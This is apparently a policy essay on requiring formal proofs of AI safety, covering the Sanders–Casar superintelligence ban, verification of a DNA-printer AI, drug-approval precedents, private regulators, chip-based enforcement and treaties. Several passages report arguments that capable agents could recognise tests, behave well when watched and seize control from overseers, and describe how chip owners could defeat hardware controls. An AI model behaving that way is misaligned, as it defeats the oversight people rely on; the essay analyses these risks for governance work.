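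Omohundro also thinks people don't need AI with goals of its own, because a system that receives a formal problem and returns a solution with a proof could solve any problem just as well. This would work only if someone can state the problem formally. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software wherever it performs better, but he doubts it will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He expects there will still be work that only unverified systems can do well, and society would have to deal with the risks of those systems.

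A capability threshold would confine the ban to the strongest models. Supporters might accept this, since those are the models that worry them most. But if the law measured capability by computing power, the threshold would gradually allow more capable systems. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of capability halves each year. After five years, a model just below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would be as capable as one that takes about 3 × 10²⁷ operations today. To prevent this, the legislature would have to keep lowering the threshold or measure capability directly with tests.

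### When a halt is the intended result

Some researchers think a system should be banned if nobody can show that it is safe. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues for this approach to long-term planning agents, which choose their actions to collect as much reward as possible over a long period. If people can withhold the reward, a sufficiently capable agent has a reason to take control away from them. Testing would be unreliable, because the agent might recognise a test and behave well, and a test realistic enough to deceive it could itself be dangerous. The article concludes that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should control the resources needed to build them.

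Bengio and Russell, who also worked on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, are among the co-authors. Their argument depends on how an agent pursues rewards, so it doesn't justify banning every general-purpose model. But it does answer the objection that a proof requirement would be absurd if nobody could meet it. If a system could permanently escape human control, being unable to show that it is safe is a good reason not to build it.

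Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed an explicit ban on superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

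The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and obtain final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would ban AI with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or help design biological weapons.

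| System | Proof required of all AI | Proof required above a threshold | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak chatbot without a proof | Banned | Allowed | Not banned unless it has a precursor trait |
| Leading general-purpose model without a proof | Banned | Banned | Banned if it has a precursor trait |
| Superintelligent system with an accepted proof | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |

Critics argue that the bill would reach products already in use. Del Schlangen points out in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that any one of six listed precursor traits is enough for a ban, and that one of them is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The bill's sponsors said in September that today's models can automate such research. The definition of superintelligence may also cover existing models, because it requires only that a system match people across a broad range of tasks.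 OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, opposes the ban, arguing that it would sacrifice medical and economic benefits to prevent risks that remain speculative, and that China would continue developing AI. A proof requirement that nobody could meet would face the same objections. The sponsors want to address the concern about China by seeking international agreements, but Roll Call reports that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

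Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for an American AI agency, thinks a temporary pause may be necessary but opposes a permanent ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre's wording would allow work on narrow tools and less capable systems to continue. Developers could build more powerful general and autonomous systems only after showing a capable independent authority "with high assurance" that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient.

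Marcus likes a conditional rule because it gives companies a standard to work towards, whereas only an act of Congress could lift a permanent ban. This helps only if developers can eventually meet the standard. Until they can, the rule would stop the most powerful systems just as a ban would. Aguirre's wording is less strict than a proof requirement, so its effect would depend on what the independent authority accepted as high assurance.

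## Who would approve specifications, world models and verifiers

A legislature can demand high assurance of safety, but someone else has to decide in each case whether the developer has provided it. Suppose a company sells a machine that prints DNA for laboratories, with an AI system that helps customers design their orders. The law requires a proof that the machine will not print dangerous sequences, so the company applies to an accredited verifier for a certificate.

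### The steps of an application

Software could help at every step, but the proof check is the only one it could settle almost alone.

| Step | What a machine can do | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Write the specification | Find orders that two drafts would treat differently | Which sequences the printer must refuse |
| Accept the world model | Find contradictions within the model or with recorded data | Whether the model leaves out a way of doing harm |
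| Check the proof | Confirm that every step follows | Which proof checker to trust |
| Match the proof to the product | Confirm that the software is the version in the proof | Whether the hardware matches its description |
| Review a change | Recheck the proof and list the assumptions that the change affects | Whether the evidence for those assumptions still applies |
| Respond to a failure | Detect a breach that leaves a record | Who should pay, and what to correct |

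The company knows its product best, so it would probably draft the specification, and it would have an interest in making the specification easy to meet. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using AI "formalizer" agents to explain each clause in ordinary language and search for outcomes that satisfy every clause but defeat the specification's purpose. For example, a formalizer might flag that the printer could still make a poison because the draft mentions only viruses. Ciliberto and colleagues have not tested the idea, and a formalizer could miss a gap.

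The world model needs more expert judgement. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for world models, level 1 is a simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 comes with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. A DNA company could probably offer level 3 at most. Even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is poisonous to people, because that also depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to observe.

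The authority has to choose a proof checker only once and can then use it for every application. Since checkers are short programs, it could commission two from separate teams and require both to accept each proof.

Ciliberto and colleagues also propose recording in advance how the parties will deal with each assumption behind a guarantee. The parties can prove the assumption, make a named party responsible for it, use measures such as monitoring to reduce the risk that it fails, or accept that risk. The DNA company could prove that its software screens every order. A public health institute could take responsibility for keeping the list of known pathogens up to date, and inspectors could place test orders to look for faults. Someone would still have to accept the risk from pathogens nobody has identified.

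In the travel contract, the family and the agency can accept a risk because they would bear most of the loss. Ciliberto and colleagues recognise that a contract can harm outsiders, and they leave other institutions to decide which contracts to permit. With the DNA printer, a new virus might infect people who never agreed to the contract, so a public authority would have to accept the remaining risk on everyone's behalf.

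### Which DNA sequences the printer should refuse

If the specification is a fixed list of forbidden sequences, nearly all the judgement lies in deciding what to put on it. Dalrymple and colleagues set a harder goal of an AI system that verifies that the risk of harmful uses of each sequence stays below a cautious limit.

Dickson doubts that anyone could build the necessary world model. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require physically simulating the virus and a whole human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

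Ammann's cell-entry rule avoids that simulation. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes comparing each protein that the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 3,000 kinds of surface protein, there would be 90,000 comparisons. Each would involve a patch of cell membrane about 200 nanometres across, which is far more manageable than a whole body.

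The printer would not print a sequence if the virus could enter cells, even if the virus would not make anyone ill. The rule would therefore block some helpful gene therapies, since many use a harmless virus to carry a gene into the patient's cells. It would probably also block work on some vaccines. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, for example, cause the body to make the protein that the coronavirus uses to enter cells.

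Suppose customers place 100,000 orders a year, 10 of them dangerous, and the rule blocks all 10 along with 2 per cent of the harmless orders. It would block about 2,010 orders, only about one in 200 of them dangerous. If a biologist could release a blocked order after an hour's review, the reviews would take about 2,000 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. But the proof would then guarantee only that the printer waits for a person's approval, and safety would depend on the reviewer recognising the 10 dangerous orders among about 2,000 harmless ones.

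Ammann proposes a more ambitious way to allow useful sequences that the rule would block. Scientists would build a collection of antibodies that neutralise the proteins the rule flags, and the printer would refuse a sequence only if no antibody could neutralise its protein. Clinics would need to be able to make the antibodies, and a monitoring network would have to detect threats early. Ammann says this is too hard with current capabilities. The scheme would also enlarge the world model, because the approver would have to accept claims about clinics and disease monitoring as well as about proteins.

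Hatfield-Dodds thinks biology is nowhere near able to support such proofs. He says supporters are asking for something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, when scientists still don't know what much of the RNA in the human body is. Even under Ammann's rule, someone would have to establish that the comparisons never miss a virus that can enter a cell, and a proof checker can't do that. For now, a company could usefully prove that its printer refuses every sequence a particular screening program flags, but this would not guarantee that the printer can never make a pathogen.

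The specification in Dalrymple and colleagues' example also requires the system to accept sequences that are good for human health. Without that clause, a printer that refused every order would meet the specification. Biologists can estimate how many gene therapies a stricter rule would block and how many more pathogens it would stop, but whether that trade-off is worthwhile is a political choice.

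### How far drug approval is a precedent

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme with drug approval, in which a company has to convince government-appointed experts that its product meets safety standards. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether the system run by the American drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), would suit the most advanced AI. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, so that the regulator uses the test results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The system works for drugs because several conditions hold:

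- Each product is an identifiable molecule.
- Companies can't easily develop and sell a drug in secret, partly because health insurers pay only for recognised treatments.
- Regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have established ways of measuring it.
- Trials include enough patients for reliable statistics.
- Companies expect to return with more drugs, so they want the regulator to think well of them.

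Formal proof would improve on drug approval in one respect, because an authority that receives a proof can run the checker itself, while a drug regulator depends on data from the company's trials. But a proof wouldn't give the authority the well-defined risks and large samples that drug regulators have. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of these perhaps the greatest obstacle to approving AI the way drugs are approved.

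Tegmark and Omohundro also overlook in their comparison that a clinical trial records what happens when patients take the drug, so a regulator can approve it without fully understanding how it works. A proof shows only what would happen to patients as the world model describes them. Drug approval is therefore a good precedent for making a company demonstrate safety before it sells a product, but a poor one for accepting a proof instead of a trial.

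Drug regulators sometimes accept a stand-in for the result that matters. Carpenter and Ezell report that in some fields they approve most or all new drugs based on measures such as tumour growth, which are available sooner than survival data. Researchers still disagree about whether this is wise. A formal specification is often a stand-in too, and AI makes relying on one more dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure may track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once an AI system searches for ways to satisfy it.

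The FDA's powers also took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and in 1962 it began requiring companies to prove that their drugs work. Carpenter and Ezell think that the conditions for approving frontier AI may not exist yet, but that regulators could learn from lighter rules and better tests. They acknowledge that this approach has a weakness, because society might not easily recover from the most severe harms.

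### Approving a product that keeps changing

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but AI developers and their customers often retrain a model or connect it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell ask which of these changes would create a new product that needs approval. Requiring approval for every change would send the verifier a constant stream of applications. A rule that covered only large changes would need a definition of "large", and it could miss small changes that make a model dangerous. The companies that adapt a model may also know too little about it to test it properly.

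Under a proof requirement, any retraining would invalidate a certificate for the model itself. The DNA company could avoid this by proving a property of the screening software that sits between the AI and the printer. In the travel contract, the parties can justify their assumptions once and then replace the agent inside the Airlock as often as they like. Similarly, the company could update its design AI every week without a new approval, as long as the AI could reach the printer only through the screening software. A chatbot that answers the public directly has no such software between it and its users, so every new version would need its own proof.

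An assumption behind a proof can also turn out to be wrong. For example, biologists might discover that a sequence the world model treats as harmless is dangerous. With Ciliberto and colleagues' record of assumptions, the verifier could find every certificate that relied on the old classification and review only the affected parts.

Experience with drugs suggests that companies may neglect this kind of follow-up. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. Certificates that expired would give companies a stronger reason to do the work, but laboratories that had come to depend on the printer would press the verifier to renew its certificate.

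### Public agencies and private regulators

A government could do the approving itself, authorise private bodies to apply its rules, or license private regulators that write rules of their own.

| | Public agency | State-approved private bodies | Competing licensed regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the detailed rules** | The agency | Lawmakers and standards organisations | Each regulator, to achieve outcomes set by the government |
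| **Expertise** | Hard to recruit on public salaries | Specialists who assess many companies | Specialists with a reason to invent better methods |
| **Who pays** | Taxpayers, or applicants through fees | Applicants | Applicants |
| **Pressure to approve** | From politicians and industry | From clients who can go elsewhere | From clients, limited by the risk of losing the licence |

A public agency doesn't have to win customers, but it would need a large expert staff. American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and AI developers face far less oversight than banks. Even experienced supervisors can approve a bad model. Their stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not consider a large enough fall in house prices. An agency may also come to serve the companies it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. Tegmark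 and Omohundro warn that corporations have become increasingly successful at capturing their regulators.

EU product law relies heavily on private organisations called notified bodies, which national governments approve. A company that wants to sell a high-risk medical device chooses a notified body and pays it for an assessment. The EU AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to pass an assessment before sale, though many developers can do this assessment themselves.

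Notified bodies can offer specialist knowledge that a government lacks, but they can miss serious problems. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. A company could commit the same kind of fraud by proving one design safe and selling another.

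In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose giving private organisations a larger role in regulating AI. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee. They argue that governments struggle to turn their aims into technical requirements quickly enough, but that if industry sets the standards instead, companies make choices about values that elected governments should make.

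In a regulatory market, the government would set an outcome, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators that could show they achieved it. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of them. Competition would give the regulators a reason to develop better tools, such as software that automatically audits a bank's transactions. A regulator could operate in several countries and adapt its service to each government's requirements. Hadfield discusses California's SB 813 as a version of the idea in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Private Governance*.

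One regulator might apply Ammann's rule to the DNA printer, while another might use a list of permitted sequences. If a third found a way to block fewer gene therapies without adding risk, it would attract customers. Regulators would not have this incentive under a single official rule.

Competition can work that way only if the government can measure safety. It can count fraudulent transactions or car accidents, but engineered pandemics are too rare to judge regulators by. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance of causing an outbreak each year, and another's have a 0.01 per cent chance. After five years, the careless regulator would have a 95 per cent chance of a clean record. If it was also cheaper, it would probably have more customers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recommends compulsory liability insurance instead, because insurers would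 risk their own money on their assessments, though no insurer could cover the largest catastrophes.

Competition between authorities doesn't always lower standards. Carpenter and Ezell point out that European drug approval used to be less strict than American approval, but it moved towards the American standard and many observers now consider it stricter. But those authorities were public and did not depend on winning customers from one another.

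Companies could buy proofs from anyone, since the government could rerun the checker and reject a bad one. But a checker can't confirm an expert's judgement that a world model is complete, and an error in that judgement can add more risk than even a very strict proven bound allows. An assessor that wanted to please a client could do the most damage here. A sensible arrangement would therefore leave the search for proofs to the market, but have a public authority choose and pay the experts who accept world models.

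### Shared specifications and public control

The experts would have less to review if many companies used the same specification. Omohundro suggests that organisations such as NIST, the American government's standards institute, could write provable contracts for security and share them across many uses. A small maker of DNA printers could then adopt a contract that specialists had already examined. But a mistake in the contract would affect every printer that relied on it, and large companies might influence the wording.

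Supporters also argue that formal specifications would give the public more control over AI than it has when companies train and test their systems in secret. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally decide how much risk to accept through collective deliberation. Ammann contrasts explicit specifications with Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles. Anyone can read the principles, but it isn't entirely clear how they affect the model's behaviour.

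Few citizens could read the specification itself. Omohundro notes that a formal text is usually 4 to 10 times as long as the informal version, so a 50-page standard would become 200 to 500 pages of code. People already rely on lawyers and campaign groups to read complicated statutes, and they could get similar help here. A formalizer could show a citizens' panel which gene therapies a draft would block and which dangerous sequences it would allow. The panel could debate those cases without reading code, though it would have to trust the formalizer to choose them fairly.

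Publishing the specification is harder to justify for DNA screening than for most products, because it would also help a terrorist look for sequences that the printer accepts. The company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it follows a secret list, but the public could not check whether the list was any good. Elected politicians could still set the acceptable level of risk and decide how much legitimate research to block, while a closed panel of biologists maintained the list.

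## Whether enforcement by chips would hold

A verifier's certificate has no effect on a chip that runs programs without checking for one. If chips are to enforce a proof requirement, manufacturers must build this check into new chips, and someone must find older chips and convert or retire them. Factories must also make the chips as designed, and owners must be unable to disable the check.

### What is ready and what is still a design

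Ansari rates how close 20 hardware methods for governing AI are to being ready for use. For some, a simple version is nearly ready but a secure version is not.

| Readiness | Monitoring and checking | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power meters, trade data, on-site inspection | Cloud companies refusing customers, export controls, duties to report large training runs |
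| Needs engineering but no new science | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registers, software that estimates a chip's location, attestation on commercial chips | Limits on the size of clusters, wider controls on chip production |
| Plausible but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, proof of how a model was trained, flexHEG, attestation that resists a hostile government | Off-switches, remote disabling, operating licences |
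| Only a concept | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties | Limits inside the chip on how fast it can exchange data with others |

Nearly everything that would make a chip block a program is in the third row. Ansari based the ratings on published research and did not survey experts, so the ratings may miss secret progress by companies or intelligence agencies. Ansari advises governments to fund the missing research before legislating, because an unenforceable mandate damages a regulator's credibility.

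Cloud companies could enforce a narrower rule much sooner by refusing to run any model that lacked a certificate. They already suspend customers and restrict access to chips. But a customer could move to a provider in another country, and the rule would not cover companies that run AI on their own chips.

### Millions of older chips

Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in controls would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 if the leading chip companies began work in December 2026. This estimate is more cautious than Petrie and Aarne's.

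Governments may have less power over chip production by then. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced chips today, so a rule for a few suppliers can cover most of the market. Ansari suggests that new factories in countries such as China, and methods of training AI across many small sites, could erode this power by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario or 2036 in an optimistic one. In the pessimistic scenario, even the fastest programme would finish at about the time that power disappeared.

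The older chips would still work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. It calculates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and companies have bought many more chips since. Missing even a small share would matter. If owners hid 1 per cent of 4 million H100s, they would have 40,000, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The cluster in the earlier example, with a quarter as many chips, took 116 days.

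Governments could instead leave older chips in place and attach devices to monitor them. Baker and colleagues describe taps that record the data passing between chips and sensors that measure the chips' power use. A trusted factory could make these devices, and their designers could put security ahead of speed. But precise monitoring might require one device for every chip, and the devices could only reveal that an owner had misreported how it used the chips, not stop an uncertified program from running.

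Baker and colleagues have in mind rules for AI work that uses thousands of chips for months, so a few missing chips make little difference. A rule about deployment is harder to enforce because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. If a server with eight chips could run a dangerous model, the 40,000 hidden chips could run 5,000 copies.

### Owners who attack their own chips

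Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to trusting the security features of AI chips:

- Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies, although some products, such as the iPhone, have become much harder to break.
- Chip companies rarely ask the best outside laboratories to attack their designs, and the leading AI chips have no separate area reserved for security.
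- Better security can make a chip slower or delay its release.
- The authority may not trust the companies that design and make the chip.
- The owner, whom the chip is supposed to restrain, also controls the building where it runs.
- Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the circuits once they have made the chip.

The first two describe past and present practice, which companies could improve. The other four would affect almost any AI chip used to enforce rules on its owner. Baker and colleagues think that without a major effort, such chips will probably contain flaws that nobody can repair and that owners can use to get around the rules.

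Intel counted 55 weaknesses found during 2024 in its own and AMD's main hardware security technologies. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and inexpensive equipment could defeat the secure modes of current Intel and AMD processors. This matters for AI chips too, because a processor's secure mode checks the H100's attestation reports. Companies developed these features mainly to protect cloud customers from one another and from the cloud provider's software. The companies generally don't promise protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine, and under a proof requirement the machine's owner could be that attacker.

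The security needed depends on the attacker. Ansari expects ordinary companies to look mostly for software weaknesses, which existing techniques can largely address. Well-funded criminal groups could physically attack selected chips. A government with a specialist laboratory could alter a chip's circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical. Ansari therefore thinks the controls need only make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and ensure that a government's tampering leaves evidence.

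That standard is reasonable for large training runs. It is less reassuring against the bioterrorist Tegmark and Omohundro describe, who might need to break only the eight chips in one server and would not care about leaving evidence.

### Whether the machine matches the proof

Even if nobody tampers with a machine, it may differ from the one described in the proof. Andrew Dickson asks how anyone could know that a DNA synthesiser has exactly the wires and transistors that the proof describes, with no hidden back door or manufacturing defect. An inspector might have to take the machine apart, and would need detailed designs that could help an attacker. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems would need intensive, continuous inspection, which he doubts AI companies would accept.

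Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system and show that nobody has changed the proof since. She suggests flexHEG as one way to do this, but accepts that people would also need to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

Her reply works best for the chatbot, because the user's computer could compare the chip's attestation report with the certificate. It is weaker for the DNA synthesiser, because a signature can identify the machine's software but can't show that its valves and chemicals match the proof. In both cases, a valid signature shows only that the device holds the right key, so it would still be valid if a factory put a genuine key into an altered chip.

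Inspectors could look for altered chips by taking apart a random sample. A sample of 300 from a delivery of a million would cost $9 million at $30,000 a chip. If 1 per cent of the delivery is altered, the sample has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. If only 100 of the million are altered, the chance is about 3 per cent.

If the factory altered every chip, all 300 would contain the change, but the inspectors would still have to recognise it. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem: checking a scanned chip against its design files. But someone with manufacturing experience told them that a change to an existing design would be hard to keep secret, because many people at the company would normally have to approve it.

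### The bet on an unpickable lock

In 2024, Goldhaber accepted Hatfield-Dodds's bet about the mechanical lock, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has a formally verified design that rules out picking, or if fewer than three matching locks exist. Otherwise, Goldhaber wins if experts have tried and failed to pick the locks by the end of 2027. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the experts must be able to study it beforehand.

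Nobody appears to have announced such a lock by early December 2026, so Hatfield-Dodds will probably win within weeks. Failure to build the lock would be weaker evidence against the idea than someone picking a verified lock, but it would still show that supporters had not completed even this modest test in more than two years. Goldhaber needed only a 1 in 11 chance of winning for the bet to be worthwhile, so he may never have expected the lock to be ready in time.

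While they were settling the terms, an onlooker asked what would count as picking the lock. It might include using a custom-made device that works the lock in a way no locksmith would expect, but presumably not using a robot arm to take the key from its owner's pocket. Another onlooker replied that defining the word was a large part of the challenge, and that an independent judge should decide whether the definition in the proof was adequate. A company that wanted to prove its chips tamper-proof would have to define tampering, which is harder because there are many more ways to interfere with a chip than to pick a lock.

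### Who could switch the chips off

Operating licences give whoever signs them a great deal of power. If an American agency held the signing keys, it could disable a foreign rival's data centres over a trade dispute. Ansari expects many countries to find this unacceptable, and considers it a political problem that engineering can't solve. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI proposals, has no power to shut down a country's reactors remotely. Within a country, an authoritarian government could abuse its control over computing, or leading AI companies could influence the rules to keep out competitors.

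Petrie and colleagues suggest that some licences should need approval from all, or a majority, of a group of governments. Suppose five governments each hold one key. If a licence needs all five signatures, any one government can shut down a rival's chips by refusing to sign. If it needs three, at least three governments would have to refuse to block it, but any three could approve a system that the other two consider dangerous.

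A chip could instead keep running until all five governments agreed to stop it. No single government could then disable a rival, but the owner could block the stop command. Expiring licences avoid that problem, but they give power to any government whose signature is required.

Nobody has built a prototype of joint control. Ansari notes that its designers would have to decide which governments could sign, how to manage the keys, and what to do if a government doesn't respond.

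Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement with less potential for abuse. A few of the owner's own chips would issue licences to all the others, while an outside authority monitored everything those chips sent and received. The authority would see every licence but could not refuse any. The arrangement may suit two countries that want to monitor each other, but it would not enforce a proof requirement, because the owner could license an unproven system and accept the consequences.

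Open designs address the separate danger that a control device might contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, public design and physically limit what the device can transmit. Publication also makes a design easier to test. One expert told Baker and colleagues about a security laboratory that does 90 per cent of its attack testing on open-source hardware, partly because the makers are more willing to fix the flaws it finds. But an open design doesn't prevent the holder of the keys from misusing them.

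### What American rules require of chips

American law already restricts where AI chips go and who may use them. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to avoid limits on shipments (BIS, 2026).

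Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, which is roughly the capacity of 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, which is a government permit that the chips don't check.

The Chip Security Act would come closer to regulating the chips themselves. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, to detect illegal diversion. The mechanism could be software, firmware or hardware. According to Newsroom America, the strictest option would make a chip signal its location. Periodic visits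 by auditors would also qualify, so the department could implement the law without changing any chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a visit they expected.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes large-scale smuggling as a threat to American export controls and location checks as a key proposal for enforcing them. Congress may soon pass a group of chip bills, including the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that lawmakers want to include the group in the annual defence bill and that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has signalled support. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott's was the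 last approval needed.

Nvidia has also begun to act without a law requiring it to. In late November it announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia had earlier declined to say whether the software could prevent smuggling.

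| Measure | Status | What the authorities would check | Would chips have to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule | In force | Where a data centre's customers are based | No |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bill | Which country is buying the chips | No |
| Chip Security Act | Bill | Whether someone has diverted an exported chip | Not if Commerce chooses audits |
| Proof requirement | No known law | Whether an accredited verifier has approved the program | Yes, if chips are to enforce it |

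None of the first three measures would require anyone to examine the program running on a chip. A chip that reported its location every hour could still run any AI system its owner chose. Enforcing safety certificates would require the kinds of control that have no working prototype yet.

Location tracking would still be a useful start, because a later law could not retire older chips that nobody could find. But the Chip Security Act would apply only to chips abroad. A proof requirement would also have to cover data centres in the United States, where many of the most capable AI systems run.

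## Whether states could make proof a term of a treaty

A country that required proof of safety on its own would slow its AI developers while foreign ones carried on, and dangerous foreign systems could still harm its people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together but did nothing about the rest of the world, another competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

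Governments are therefore in much the same position as the two firms in the market section, which both skipped verification although both would have been better off if both had verified. A treaty could solve the problem, but only if each side could tell that the other was complying. Baker and colleagues think that without that assurance, states may refuse to limit their own AI. They also report that by 2025 American and Chinese lawmakers had both backed away from stricter proposals, partly because they feared falling behind.

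Formal proofs suit treaties between rivals because each state can check a proof without trusting whoever supplied it. Suppose the United States and China agree that every DNA printer must refuse the sequences on a shared list of pathogens. An American company sends the Chinese government its screening software and a proof that the software refuses them all. Chinese officials can run the proof through a checker that Chinese programmers wrote. A report of successful tests would be less convincing, because the company could have chosen tests it knew it would pass. Even with the proof, Chinese officials would still need to find out whether the printers in American laboratories run this software and whether there are any undeclared printers.

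### Checking a proof without seeing the program

The company may not want to give its software to a rival government. A zero-knowledge proof could let it keep the software secret, and a puzzle about colouring a map shows how. The company claims that it can colour a certain map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. It wants to convince an inspector without revealing the colouring:

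1. The company swaps the three colours at random, for example by turning every red country blue and every blue one red, and covers all the countries.
2. The inspector chooses one border.
3. The company uncovers the two countries on either side, which must have different colours.
4. The company covers them, swaps the colours at random again, and the inspector chooses another border.

The inspector sees two different colours each time, but can't combine the rounds into a complete colouring because the colours keep changing. If the company is bluffing, at least one border has the same colour on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, a bluff has at most a 99 per cent chance of going undetected in one round, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance over 1,000 rounds.

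Mathematicians can turn the claim that a formal proof of a certain length exists into a map that has a valid colouring only if the claim is true. Practical systems use faster methods, but the principle is the same. The company would publish its program's hash, then show that it has both a program with that hash and a proof that this program meets the specification. Chips in the company's machines could then attest that they run the program with the published hash.

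The inspector must still be able to read the specification and the world model, or the result would mean nothing. That is no obstacle for a shared list of pathogens, but a government might refuse to reveal a world model of its power grid or military networks. Computation may be less of a problem than it is for zero-knowledge proofs that a neural network produced a given answer, because the company has to show only that the proof checker accepted the proof and that the hash matches. That should be manageable for a small screening program, but hashing a large neural network in this way would take much more computation.

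### Three rules a treaty could contain

States could agree to limit computation, run only approved programs, or deploy only AI that someone has proved safe. Chips can already count operations in principle, as the cluster example showed, but no one can tell from the count what a system will do.

| | Limit on computation | Approved programs only | Proof of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | Nobody trains a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Large data centres run only programs on a joint list | Nobody deploys a powerful AI system without a machine-checked proof |
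| **What inspectors check** | How many chips exist, where they are and how much they compute | Whether the program running has the hash on the list | The program's hash, the proof, and whether the world model matches reality |
| **What states must agree on** | A number and a way of counting | Who approves programs | The specification, the world model and the proof checker |
| **What could still go wrong** | A model below the limit is dangerous | An approved program is dangerous | The specification omits a harm, or the world model is wrong |

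Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared uses of AI chips are genuine and follow the rules, and that the state has no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. The search for hidden chips is the same for every rule in the table. Under a proof requirement, checking whether a declared program follows the rules could be quick, once the states had agreed what the program must prove.

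States would find it difficult to agree on the specification. If a treaty required proof that an AI system won't help anyone attack computer networks, each government would probably want an exemption for its own intelligence agencies. A government that censors its critics might also want the specification to cover political speech, which other governments would reject.

Even if states agreed on the wording, someone would have to judge the world model. Each government would have a reason to accept weak models from its own companies and to find fault with those of its rivals. A proof checker can't settle that dispute, so the states would again have to depend on trust. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about simpler rules. Inspectors can confirm that a model used fewer than a set number of operations, but someone must separately determine whether that limit addresses the danger.

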